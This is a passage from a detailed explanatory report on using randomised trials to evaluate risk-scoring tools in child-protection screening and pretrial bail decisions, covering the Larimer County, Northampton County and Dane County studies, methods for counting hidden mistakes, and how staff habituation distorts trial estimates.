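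The largest difference was among children who scored 20 but were not investigated. Their later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the tool, compared with 0.1 when teams had it. With the tool, teams investigated about as many children who scored 20 as they did without it, but they seem to have chosen the ones in greater danger. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.070), but it suggests that requiring a visit to every family with a score of 20 would have added many visits and prevented little further harm.

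Teams' notes shifted towards family structure and recent events, but this fits the account only loosely because the changes were small compared with the 21% fall in injuries. References to siblings or custody appeared in about 63% of discussions with the tool and 59% without it. Words about timing, such as "new", "past" or "urgent", appeared in 69% with the tool and 65% without it.

The later estimate amounts to 34 fewer injury admissions per 1,000 children. Suppose the tool led teams to redirect 100 of every 300 investigations to different children. For the explanation to hold, each redirected investigation would have to prevent roughly a third of an admission more than the investigation it replaced, which is twice as many admissions as the average child had in total. This is possible because hospital visits are concentrated among a few children, but investigations would have to be very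 effective for those children. The true effect may well be smaller than the estimate.

### Northampton County and a more direct route

A second trial found that staff did move help towards children with high scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score alongside the standard case records. When supervisors had the score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care and to receive services, while little changed for lower-risk cases. Later maltreatment referrals fell. The trial found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

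| | Grimon and Mills | Baron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Teams of about six | Supervisors |
| Decision | Whether to investigate a report | Which cases need closer scrutiny |
| Change in decisions | Same number of investigations, apparently of children in more danger | More placements and services at the highest scores |
| Main later outcome | Hospital visits | New maltreatment referrals |
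| Race | Possibly fewer investigations of low-scoring Black children | No evidence of wider disparities |

The type of decision may explain much of the contrast. A hotline team is responding to a new allegation, and the law may determine what they do regardless of the score. In Larimer County, staff had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history, and could not investigate a family with a long history if the new report didn't amount to abuse or neglect. A supervisor deciding how closely to look at a case may have more room to act on a prediction. Group discussion could also matter, since a team of six has more chances to notice something the score leaves out. With only two trials that differ in so many ways, nobody can tell which difference was responsible.

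An agency planning its own trial should measure more than whether decisions follow the score. In Larimer County, someone who looked only at that would have concluded that the tool did nothing. In Northampton County, the same measure would have shown a clear response, but not whether that response was good for the children.

More foster care does not necessarily benefit children, and counting every extra placement in a trial as a success would assume that it does. NCCPR, an American advocacy group that campaigns against needless removals and strongly opposes these tools, argues that forcing children into foster care is often a form of maltreatment, and that studies keep finding high rates of abuse in foster care. To find out whether the additional placements in Northampton County helped, one would have to compare how those children fared with how similar children fared at home.

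### Whether withholding the score is fair

The obvious objection to these trials is that they withhold help. It seems wrong to hide a score at random if it could have alerted a team to a child in danger. Neither the children nor their parents can consent, and the parents often never learn that anyone reported them.

Before a trial, nobody knows whether the score helps. Families in the group without it get the same discussion that every family got the year before. Families in the tool group also face a risk, because a misleading score could lead to an unnecessary investigation or prevent a needed one. Launching the tool for everyone would expose all families to that risk and make it much harder to find out whether the risk was justified.

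This reply weakens as evidence builds up. If Grimon and Mills are right, about 20 children without the tool suffered severe harm that its use would have prevented. An agency can limit the problem by having someone independent check the results at fixed dates and end the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse. It can also give every office the tool eventually and randomise only the order in which they get it. Urgent cases should bypass the trial, as emergencies did in Larimer County.

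Showing staff every very high score, whichever group the family was in, makes sense only if there is already good evidence that staff miss these children without the score. The apparent benefit in Larimer County was greatest among the highest-scoring children, so exempting them from randomisation would remove the cases from which researchers could learn the most.

Ethics boards at both authors' universities approved the analysis of the Larimer County data. Whether a county should randomise access at all is a broader question, and the county ought to answer it publicly before it starts.

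### Whether new reports measure harm

Child-protection agencies like to count re-referrals (new reports about the same child) because they are plentiful and already in the files. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, treated a decision not to investigate in Allegheny County as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. This measure misses abuse that nobody reports, such as a parent beating a child in secret, and counts a decision as wrong if a teacher calls twice about dirty clothes.

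Allegheny County stopped using its model to predict re-referral because a high predicted chance of re-referral did not necessarily indicate serious abuse or neglect, according to the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

Re-referral is easier to defend as an outcome in a randomised trial than as a target for prediction. Some neighbourhoods and schools report more families than others, but randomising spreads those families evenly across both groups. Re-referral rates can still mislead if the tool changes how closely other people watch the family. More services bring more professionals into a home, and many of them are legally obliged to report what they see, so re-referrals could rise even if the child were safer. Foster care can lower re-referrals, because neighbours and teachers have less reason to report the parents once the child has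 left home.

Both could have happened in Northampton County, where services and placements increased together. The fall in referrals is encouraging, particularly if extra contact with professionals would otherwise have increased them. But some of the fall may be because more children were no longer living at home. Comparing the two groups on an outcome that is still recorded for children in care, such as hospital visits, would help to distinguish these explanations.

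In Larimer County, re-referrals would not have revealed any effect that showed up in the hospital records. Grimon and Mills found that 61.2% of children in the group without scores had at least one new report. They estimated that the tool reduced that share by 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, which is compatible with no effect.

Hospital records also have weaknesses. They include injuries unrelated to maltreatment, such as those from football, and a parent who fears another report may avoid the hospital. Grimon and Mills tested for avoidance by looking at visits that should not depend on maltreatment. Lower-priority visits barely changed, which is somewhat reassuring, although the estimate was imprecise. Cancer visits did not change significantly either, but there were only about three per 1,000 children, so that test had little chance of detecting avoidance. An agency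 would do best to choose a few outcomes with different weaknesses and put more trust in a result that appears in several of them.

### Whether the developers' involvement matters

The tool's developers, who had an interest in a good result, were closely involved in the Larimer County trial. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, led by Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool, assigned the families and gave the researchers the scores and assignments. The trial was also part of a wider research programme that Vaithianathan led with Emily Putnam-Hornstein.

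Grimon and Mills were not the developers. They had separate funding from Princeton, registered the trial in advance, and took their main outcome from hospital records that the developers did not have. They also listed the assignment errors and departures from the original plan in detail. Outsiders can tell from these disclosures that the first-year sample was chosen later, but none of this suggests that anyone steered the result.

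The developers' involvement still caused problems, because the assignment faults arose in their software and the researchers had to repair them afterwards. It would be safer for somebody with no stake in the tool to generate the assignments and keep the only master copy, while the developers supply only the scores.

The close involvement of Larimer County's staff also makes it harder to know what another county should expect from the tool. They helped design it, learned what it left out and practised on examples in which following the score would have been wrong. A county that buys the same software and just gives its staff a two-page guide might get the scores without the careful discussion that seems to have made them useful.

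## Measuring decision quality when some outcomes are never seen

The Colorado researchers could follow children through hospital records whatever the team had decided. Bail decisions are harder to judge. At a first court hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge either releases the arrested person on a signature bond, which is a promise to come back to court, or sets cash bail, which the person has to deposit with the court to go free before trial. If police arrest someone again a month after release on a signature bond, the records show that the judge took a risk that went badly. If the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, the records cannot show that, which is the selective labels problem again.

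A county should compare how many people police rearrest with and without a tool, but that comparison can miss a real improvement. If a tool persuaded judges to stop requiring cash bail from 100 harmless people, the number of new arrests would stay the same, even though those people would be much better off.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomised trial can reveal whether a tool increases or reduces such unnecessary decisions, even though nobody can count them.

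### Two kinds of mistake

The method evaluates every decision against one potential outcome, what the person would do if released on a signature bond. In the rest of this section, "offend" means that police arrest the person again before the case ends.

| | Would not offend on a signature bond | Would offend on a signature bond |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives a signature bond | True negative (visible) | False negative (visible) |
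| Judge sets cash bail | False positive (hidden) | True positive (hidden) |

A false negative is a signature bond for someone who goes on to offend, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have offended without it. The county can wait and count how many people given signature bonds offend and how many do not. It also knows how many people were given cash bail, but not how many of them would have offended without it.

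Most people would not regard the two mistakes as equally bad, so Ben-Michael and colleagues give false positives a weight, ℓ, and count each false negative as 1. If ℓ is 0.5, two unnecessary demands for cash are as bad as one release that ends in a new arrest. If ℓ is 2, one unnecessary demand is as bad as two such releases. The total, which they call the classification risk, is

risk = FN + ℓ × FP

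where FN and FP are the shares of all cases that end in each mistake.

### Why randomisation reveals the change

Randomising which hearings come with the tool makes the two groups of people alike on average, and that includes how they would behave on a signature bond. If 70% of the people in one group would not offend, about 70% of those in the other group would not offend either. The judge's decisions only sort these harmless people into true negatives, who get a signature bond, and false positives, who get cash bail. Writing 1 for the group with the tool and 0 for the group without it,

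FP₁ + TN₁ = FP₀ + TN₀

so

FP₁ − FP₀ = −(TN₁ − TN₀)

The left side is hidden, but the right side contains only people with signature bonds, whom the county can follow. If the tool group has 25 fewer true negatives, those 25 harmless people must have got cash bail. The change in risk is therefore

change in risk = (FN₁ − FN₀) − ℓ(TN₁ − TN₀)

An analyst can calculate the change in risk without special software. Each signature bond gets a score of 1 if the person offends and −ℓ if not, and each cash bail gets 0. The change in risk is the average score with the tool minus the average without it, and neither average means much on its own.

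Here is an invented example with 1,000 hearings in each group:

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bonds | 600 | 560 | −40 |
| False negatives (released, offended) | 120 | 105 | −15 |
| True negatives (released, did not offend) | 480 | 455 | −25 |
| False positives (unnecessary cash bail) | Unknown | Unknown | +25 |

Per 1,000 hearings, the tool prevents 15 false negatives and adds 25 false positives, so the change in risk is −15 + 25ℓ. Risk falls only if ℓ is below 15/25, or 0.6. A county should keep this tool if it considers an unnecessary demand for cash half as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest, but not if it considers the two equally bad, because the tool adds a net 10 mistakes.

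The total number of mistakes remains very uncertain. Without the tool, anywhere from none to all of the 400 people on cash bail might have been harmless, so the judge made between 120 and 520 mistakes. With the tool, the range is 130 to 530. Although the ranges overlap almost completely, the judge made 10 more mistakes with the tool, however many of the 400 were harmless.

Measuring only the share of released people who offended would have made this tool look better than it is. That share fell from 20% to just under 19%, which a county might well announce as a success. The fall does show some skill, because the tool's net effect was to catch 15 people who would have offended, whereas picking 40 more people for cash bail at random from the 600 would have caught only about 8. But the measure leaves out the 25 harmless people who also had to find bail money.

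The weight matters less when the tool doesn't change how many people the judge releases. If both groups had 600 signature bonds and the tool group had 15 fewer false negatives, it would also have 15 more true negatives, and so 15 fewer false positives. Because both kinds of mistake would fall, the tool would help whatever the value of ℓ. This makes the Larimer County result easier to interpret. Teams there investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, so if the tool reduced later harm among the children they left alone, it also reduced unnecessary visits. This assumes that a visit counts as necessary only when harm would have followed without the visit.

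Chance is a bigger obstacle than the hidden outcomes. With 1,000 hearings in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the fall of 15 false negatives would run from a fall of about 43 to a rise of about 13. A county would need about 7,000 hearings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that size. It should also choose a value of ℓ, or at least a range, before it sees the results, so that supporters and opponents of the tool can't each pick a weight that suits them.

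### Three assumptions

The formula works only if three things are true.

- Nothing that affects people's behaviour or the judge's decisions also affects which cases get the tool. Random assignment ensures this, apart from chance.
- Every kind of case has some chance of being in either group. If a county always showed the judge the highest scores, it would learn nothing about the tool's effect on the highest-scoring people.
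- The output affects what people do only by changing the judge's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this single-blinding, because it holds if the arrested person doesn't know whether the judge saw the tool.

The third assumption is the easiest to violate without noticing. Suppose a tool changes no bail decisions but prompts the judge to order closer supervision, which stops 10 released people from offending. False negatives fall by 10 and true negatives rise by 10. The formula would then report 10 fewer false positives, although the same people would still get cash bail. That half of the apparent improvement in decisions would be an illusion. The other half, the fall in false negatives, would reflect a real improvement in behaviour, but it would be due to supervision rather than better bail decisions.

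Ben-Michael and colleagues also assume no contamination between hearings. They keep only each person's first arrest during the trial, which rules out contamination from a judge remembering that person's earlier score.

### The Dane County trial

The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School designed a trial with Dane County to test the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk tool that dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA uses a person's age, criminal history and current charge, but not race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and another for the risk of missing court, and it flags people at higher risk of arrest for a violent crime. A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, combines the scores and the flag with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, and a level of supervision. The judge (formally a court commissioner) can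 ignore the recommendation.

The randomisation ran from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019 and needed no software. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the history behind them only if the case number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). Only the clerk knew which number was next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. In every hearing the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details such as the person's job or family.

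*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the county made other changes during the study period, such as sending more text reminders about court dates and testing people for drugs less often. These changes applied to both groups in the trial, so they did not distort the comparison.

The final report came out in January 2024. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that the printout moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. The shift was clear among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest:

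| Decision at a score of 5 | With the PSA | Without the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 25% | 23% |

Most people who lost a signature bond because of the tool were therefore asked for a fairly small amount of cash. The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant.

The PSA changed judges' decisions, but Danser and colleagues detected no resulting benefit or harm. Police made at least one new arrest before the case ended in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% of cases without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found no significant effect on arrests for violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness.

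### Why the decisions changed and the outcomes did not

Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations and say that neither is certain.

The PSA did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before trial, those with high risk scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores, so a judge would gain little by giving such a score more weight.

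Selective labels complicate this evidence too, because it leaves out people who stayed in jail throughout. If high-scoring people went free mainly when the judge knew something reassuring about them, such as a steady job, those who were out of jail would be safer than high-scoring people in general, and the score would look weaker than it is. Supervision could have the same effect if judges ordered more of it for people with high scores. These possibilities don't show that the PSA was accurate, but they mean the flat pattern doesn't prove it was useless.

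The other explanation is that bail did little. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people were deterrable, meaning they would, for example, offend or miss court on a signature bond but not on a low cash bail. The other 95% would behave the same way whatever the judge decided.

If that is right, even a perfect score could have prevented few new arrests. At a score of 5, the PSA moved about 13 people in 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5% of those 13 were deterrable, the change would prevent less than one new arrest per 100 hearings. The trial could not have detected an effect that small. Ben-Michael and colleagues say their 1,891 cases are around 40% of those in the trial, which implies a total of roughly 4,700. With that many cases, the 95% confidence interval for the one-percentage-point difference in new arrests would run from a fall of about 1.5 percentage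 points to a rise of about 3.5.

The 5% figure warrants some caution because it depends on both of a person's potential outcomes, with and without cash bail. Estimating it therefore requires stronger assumptions than the formula for the change in mistakes does.

Both explanations could be true, but they lead to different advice. If weak scores are the problem, a better model might help. If bail rarely changes behaviour, the county would do better to work on something that does, and a more accurate model would mainly help identify people who don't need cash bail.

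### What the interim data show about judges' mistakes

The final report compares decisions and outcomes but, at least in its published summary, does not estimate false positives with the new formula. Ben-Michael and colleagues do estimate them, using an earlier and smaller dataset from the same trial, with 1,891 first arrests from the first year. They describe the results as an illustration of the method, not the trial's final analysis. Their paper appeared 20 months after the final report, so readers can easily mistake its figures for the newer evidence.

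In these data, judges agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they had not seen it and 75.5% when they had. The rise of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The bounds explained earlier imply that the printout changed somewhere between about 6% and 55% of decisions.

The overall rate of signature bonds did not show this, because two opposite shifts cancelled out. Judges gave 705 signature bonds in each group, about 75% of cases. When the PSA recommended cash bail, judges set it in 52% of cases with the printout and 43% without it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, they set cash bail in 11% of cases with the printout and 15% without it.

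Imai and colleagues published the counts from a slightly earlier version of the same data, which makes it possible to try the formula on real cases:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 | 705 |
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 211 | 202 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 | 503 |

Per 1,000 hearings, false negatives fell from 224 to 213, and true negatives rose from 524 to 531, so false positives fell by about 7. A drop in both kinds of mistake would favour the PSA at any value of ℓ if the result were reliable. But the 95% confidence interval for false negatives runs from a fall of about 48 to a rise of about 27, and the one for false positives is wider. With updated outcomes and statistical adjustment, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either mistake. They describe the estimates as relatively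 precise, but the intervals above include effects that a county would care about.

They also looked at whether seeing the PSA printout made the judge better at knowing when to overrule its recommendation. For example, the judge might have become better at picking out which people recommended for cash bail could safely go home on a signature bond. They found no significant evidence of such an improvement.

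It is also doubtful whether the trial fully met the third assumption. Danser and colleagues note that the prosecution and defence lawyers saw the printout as well as the judge. A defence lawyer who sees a high score for missing court might remind the client more often about the next date. The printout also recommended a level of supervision, but Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse only the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. If the PSA changed supervision, the people released in the two groups would have faced different conditions. New arrests and missed court dates hardly differed between the groups, so any such effect was probably small. A future trial could still record supervision separately and keep the printout from the lawyers.

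### Comparing judges with an algorithm that decides alone

In the trial, the PSA never decided a case alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues can still compare its recommendations with the judge's decisions, because staff calculated the PSA's recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge didn't see it.

Where the judge and the PSA agree, they make the same mistakes, so only their disagreements affect how they compare. Another invented example, with numbers fairly close to the trial's, has about 1,000 people. An algorithm would set cash bail for 200 whom the judge released on a signature bond, and would release 90 for whom the judge set cash bail.

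The county knows what happened to the 200. If 60 of them offended, the algorithm would have avoided 60 false negatives and made 140 false positives, a change in risk of −60 + 140ℓ. Nobody knows what the 90 would have done on a signature bond. At best for the algorithm, all of them were harmless, and releasing them would have avoided 90 false positives. At worst, all of them would have offended, and releasing them would have added 90 false negatives. Altogether, the algorithm's risk minus the judge's is between

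−60 + 50ℓ and 30 + 140ℓ

If ℓ is above 1.2, both ends of the range are above zero, so the judge does better than the algorithm whatever the 90 would have done. If ℓ is below 1.2, which of the two does better depends on what the 90 would have done. The upper end is never below zero, so these data could not prove the algorithm better at any value of ℓ.

Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by using both halves of the trial. Some people given cash bail by a judge who had not seen the PSA have counterparts in the other group who got a signature bond after the judge saw it. What those counterparts did limits what the people given cash bail could have done. The range is also narrower when the judge seldom sets cash bail against the algorithm's advice, because only those cases have a hidden outcome.

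The PSA alone would have made substantially more false positives than the judge, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. When the outcome was a new arrest, and after allowing for chance, the judge alone was better if ℓ was at least 1.78, and the PSA alone was not clearly better at any ℓ from 0.01 to 100. In an earlier draft, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues' *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the judge was also better if ℓ was at least 1.63 for missed court dates and at least 0.35 for arrests for violent crime.

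The paper's conclusion that the PSA is less accurate than human decisions is slightly overstated for new arrests among all defendants. When both mistakes count equally (ℓ = 1, which is below 1.78), the data do not settle whether the PSA or the judge makes fewer mistakes. The conclusion depends on treating unnecessary cash bail as nearly twice as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Some people hold that view because the person on cash bail has not yet had a trial, but it is a moral judgment, not a finding about accuracy. The evidence against the PSA is stronger for non-white defendants, for whom it made significantly more mistakes than the judge even with equal weights. For white defendants and for women, the comparison was inconclusive.

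Researchers can use the same stored cases to test an algorithm that nobody used in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs for each person to Llama 3, an open-source language model. According to the 2024 draft, they asked the model to act as a Dane County judge, mentioned the risks of both unnecessary incarceration and release, and requested a 0 or a 1 with an explanation. Llama 3 made substantially more false positives than the judge, overall and in every group, but the difference in false negatives was generally not significant.

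This is a useful demonstration of the method but weak evidence about language models. Llama 3 is now an old model, and the researchers used only one prompt. A prompt with more emphasis on avoiding unnecessary cash bail might have made its decisions more lenient. Unlike the model, the judge also had the police officer's account and whatever the lawyers said. A county could test a current model on the same records, with several prompts, at little cost.

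### When to show the output

Since a tool might help with some cases and not others, a county could show its output only where it helps. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the interim data to look for a rule for deciding when to show it. They considered simple rules based on the PSA's three scores, and required that output shown at one level of risk also be shown at every higher level. They picked the rule with the fewest mistakes, counting both kinds equally.

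When the outcome was new arrests, the best rule was to show judges the PSA only when the defendant had the violence flag and fairly high scores for both other risks. Of the 1,891 people, 303 had the flag, so the rule would hide the PSA in at least 84% of hearings. It would prevent about 10 mistakes per 1,000 hearings compared with never showing the PSA.

They also looked for a rule on when a judge should simply follow the recommendation. Because some outcomes are hidden, under this rule the judge follows the PSA only where doing so would reduce mistakes even on the worst assumption about the hidden cases. The rule again picked out people with the flag and high scores, and its guaranteed gain was about 4 fewer mistakes per 1,000.

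This evidence is too weak to justify a county adopting either rule. The gains are small, and the researchers estimated them from the same cases they used to choose the rules, which tends to make a rule look better than it will be on new cases. The 2024 draft also gives a more specific reason for doubt in its results for the reverse type of rule, which shows the output for people with lower scores and hides it for those with higher ones. For new arrests, the best reverse rule prevented almost as many mistakes, between 8 and 9 per 1,000. For missed court dates and violent crime, reverse rules did much better, with gains of about 32 and 22 per 1,000, compared with about 1 per 1,000 for rules that showed the output for people with higher scores.

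It's hard to see why the PSA would help judges with high-risk people if the goal is to prevent new arrests, but with low-risk people if the goal is to prevent missed court dates. Perhaps the printout reassures judges about low-risk people who would have come to court anyway. More likely, much of the pattern is noise. A county that wanted a rule for when to show judges the PSA could use the first half of a trial to choose one and the second half to test it.

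### Mistakes that a different decision would not have prevented

The formula uses only what people would do on a signature bond, not what they would do on cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this an important limitation.

The 2024 draft divides people into three groups. Safe people would not offend whether the judge chose a signature bond or cash bail, preventable cases would offend only on a signature bond, and risky people would offend on either. The formula counts a signature bond for a risky person as a mistake and cash bail as correct, even though that person would offend either way.

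This matters a lot if Danser and colleagues are right that only about 5% of people are deterrable. That would be 50 people per 1,000, but the interim data contain more than 200 false negatives per 1,000. Cash bail would then not have prevented the new arrest in at least three-quarters of those false negatives. In the same data, cash bail did not prevent a new arrest for 110 of the 481 people who had it (23%).

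The invented tool looks worse when judged this way. It prevented 15 false negatives but caused 25 false positives, which was worthwhile if ℓ was below 0.6. If only 3 of those 15 people were preventable cases, the tool avoided 3 new arrests, and the 25 unnecessary demands for cash would be worthwhile only if ℓ was below 0.12. The other 12, who were risky cases, would also have had to find the money, and nobody would have benefited. An agency that used only the baseline formula could keep a tool that achieved very little.

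For this reason the formula is best suited to decisions that reliably work. If a treatment cures nearly everyone who needs it and does nothing for those who don't, a doctor needs to know almost nothing beyond what would happen without it. Where the decision may not work, as with bail or a home visit, the agency also needs to compare the final outcomes of the two groups. In Dane County that comparison is probably more informative than the formula.

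The yes-or-no format also loses information because it treats cash bail of $100 and cash bail of $10,000 as the same decision. In their interim report, Greiner and colleagues found that bail types and amounts varied less when judges had the PSA, which might matter to defendants even if the number of cash bails stayed the same. Cash bail is also different from jail. Some people pay it and go home, while some with signature bonds stay in jail because, for example, immigration officials have asked the jail to hold them. People held this way can't commit a new crime in the community, so the data may count them as safe releases.

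### New arrests are not the same as new crimes

The outcome in all these calculations is whether police arrested the person again. Greiner and colleagues similarly describe the PSA's score as the risk of being "arrested or cited" for new criminal activity. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and police arrest some people who have done nothing wrong.

Randomisation doesn't solve this problem. It makes the groups alike in how often police would arrest people on signature bonds, so the formula gives an unbiased estimate for arrests, but the result for crime could be different. Suppose two men each sell drugs while awaiting trial, and police arrest only the one whose street they patrol every evening. The formula counts his release as a mistake and the other man's as correct. A tool that steered judges towards cash bail for people from heavily patrolled streets would therefore appear to improve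 their decisions, even if it didn't help them tell who would commit a crime.

The bias would carry over into comparisons between racial groups if police patrol some groups' neighbourhoods more heavily. Releasing people from those groups would look like a mistake more often, and cash bail would look necessary more often. An agency can check how much this matters by repeating the analysis with outcomes that depend less on where police patrol. Missed court dates are one option, because the court records them for everyone, though people can miss court for reasons such as a work shift they couldn't swap. Arrests for serious violence are another, since victims and witnesses often report those crimes. But only 109 of the 1,891 people in the interim data had such an arrest, so it would be hard to tell whether a tool had changed how many there were, even in a trial the size of Dane County's.

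## How effects change as users get used to the tool

The Dane County judge received the PSA printout in about half of all hearings for two and a half years. A judge may use the printout differently after reading 500 of them, but the trial's results combine early and late hearings. The judge also kept switching between deciding with the printout and without it, which would not happen if the county used it in every case.

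### Three ways behaviour changes

Users may defer to a tool more over time. After months of mostly sensible recommendations, a benefits officer may stop checking them and agree out of habit. Users may also tire of a tool's warnings, which doctors call alert fatigue. A nurse who keeps getting sepsis warnings for patients who don't have it may start closing the warnings unread. Or users may become better calibrated, meaning they learn when to trust the tool. A radiologist might notice that the software often mistakes old scars for tumours, and ignore it only when there is a scar.

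A trial that randomises by case underestimates all three changes because everyone in it makes some decisions with the output and some without. A nurse who gets the warning for half her patients gets half as much practice using it and is annoyed by it half as often. The trial measures the warning's effect on a nurse who sees it half the time, but the hospital wants to know its effect when she sees it for every patient.

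Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, calculate the size of this error using simple models in which habits build up with exposure. Suppose decisions are yes or no and a tool is right 80% of the time. If growing deference makes staff agree with 20 more recommendations in every 100, 16 of those decisions become right and 4 become wrong, so accuracy rises by 12 points. In a long trial that shows the output in half the cases, the habit grows only half as strong, so it raises accuracy by 6 points. The other two rows of this table assume changes of the same size.

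| What happens when staff see every output | Change in accuracy | Part the trial detects | Trial's estimate of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing deference: 20 points more agreement | +12 points | +6 points | 6 points too low |
| Alert fatigue: 20 points less agreement | −12 points | −6 points | 6 points too high |
| Better calibration: 20 points more agreement with right outputs, 20 points less with wrong ones | +20 points | +10 points | 10 points too low |

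Growing deference improves accuracy here because the model assumes that the extra agreement falls equally on right and wrong recommendations. But skilled staff already agree with most of the right ones, so any extra agreement would mostly be with wrong ones. In the invented South office described earlier, staff overrode 160 of 1,000 recommendations, and 120 of those overrides were correct. If habit halved both correct and mistaken overrides, staff would avoid 20 mistakes and make 60 new ones. A trial that randomised by case would miss about half of that harm, and so make the tool look better than it is.

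The alert-fatigue model also depends on users learning quickly that an output was wrong. A nurse often learns of an error within hours, but a hotline screener may never find out. Screeners could still tire of a tool that rates too many families high risk.

### How a trial's set-up affects its result

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that researchers can unintentionally change how users respond through their choices of how many cases get the output, where to set the cut-off for "high risk", and which model to use. A judge who sees a score in only some cases might ignore it in all of them to treat people consistently. A low cut-off produces more high-risk warnings than anyone can act on, and users trust an inaccurate model less.

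To show the effect of the first choice, Raji and Liu compare two ways of running a trial with two identical judges. In one, each judge sees the output in half of their cases. In the other, one judge always sees it and the other never does. Half of all cases get the output either way, but if judges respond more to a tool they see more often, the second trial finds a larger effect on decisions. The difference is

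*aρ* / 2

where *a* is how much more likely a judge who always sees the output is to give way to it than one who has hardly ever seen it, and *ρ* is the share of cases in which the tool recommends cash bail minus the share in which the judge would set it unaided. If *a* is 0.4 and the tool recommends cash bail in 50% of cases where judges would set it in 20%, the first trial underestimates the rise in cash bail by 6 percentage points.

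The error is in the opposite direction if judges respond less as they see more high-risk outputs. With the same numbers, and half of all outputs high risk, the first trial overestimates the rise by 3 points. An agency that doesn't know how its staff react can't tell whether to correct the result up or down.

Raji and Liu also simulated several judges using the Dane County data. When they varied how the cases with the PSA were divided among the judges, the estimated effect on decisions changed by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. These results show how large the distortion could be, but they don't measure it in Dane County, because Raji and Liu wrote the rules for how the simulated judges behaved.

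Imai and colleagues had checked whether earlier cases in the Dane County trial affected later decisions and found no significant evidence that they did. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected the changes they describe. It looked for effects of the order in which cases with and without the printout arrived. But the judge saw the printout in about half the cases throughout, so after enough cases the judge's average exposure was about the same in any order.

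An agency can test whether the effect of a tool's output depends on how often staff see it by randomly assigning staff to see it in, say, a quarter, half or all of their cases. If each output is more likely to change the decisions of staff who see outputs often, a trial that showed everyone the output in half their cases would underestimate the tool's influence when it is used in every case.

### Four effects instead of one

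Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that separate a tool's first impact from what happens with practice. Each compares decision outcomes at time *t* between people with different histories of using the tool. In the examples here, the outcome is accuracy, the share of decisions that are right.

| Effect | Symbol | Accuracy of these users | Minus the accuracy of these users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | *τ* | Had the output in every case so far | Never had it |
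| Immediate | *δ* | Get it for the first time now | Never had it |
| Habituation | *Δ* | Had it in every case so far | Get it for the first time now |
| Skilling | *λ* | Had it until now and have just lost it | Never had it |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects:

*τ* = *δ* + *Δ*

This has to be true because first-time users appear in both effects on the right, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel out.

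Suppose that without an alert, nurses correctly identify which patients need urgent care 70% of the time. Nurses who get the alert for the first time are right 76% of the time, so the immediate effect is +6 points. Those who have had it for months are right only 71% of the time, because they have started to ignore it. The habituation effect is 71 − 76 = −5 points, and the global effect is 6 − 5 = +1 point.

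The alert gives a benefit of 6 points when nurses still read it, but a long trial in which some nurses always got it and others never did would find a benefit of about 1 point. The hospital might reasonably scrap the alert based on that result. If the nurses ignore it because it goes off too often, however, the hospital may recover much of the lost benefit by showing it for fewer patients. An alert that added 1 point on first use and never became less effective would produce the same trial result, but there would be no lost benefit to recover.

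If the trial randomised by patient instead, nurses would get the alert for half their patients and develop about half the fatigue, so the trial would find a benefit of roughly 3.5 points. The benefit would be smaller after launch, when nurses would get the alert for all their patients and develop the full fatigue.

When the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive, users do worse at first and improve with practice, which they should get in training, where mistakes don't harm anyone. When the immediate effect is positive and the habituation effect is negative, as with the nurses, Wang and Baiocchi point out that the signs of the effects don't show whether users have become too trusting or stopped paying attention, and they recommend interviews to find out. The agreement rate can also help. If users agree with the tool more often as their accuracy falls, too much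 trust is the more likely cause. If they agree with it less often, inattention is more likely.

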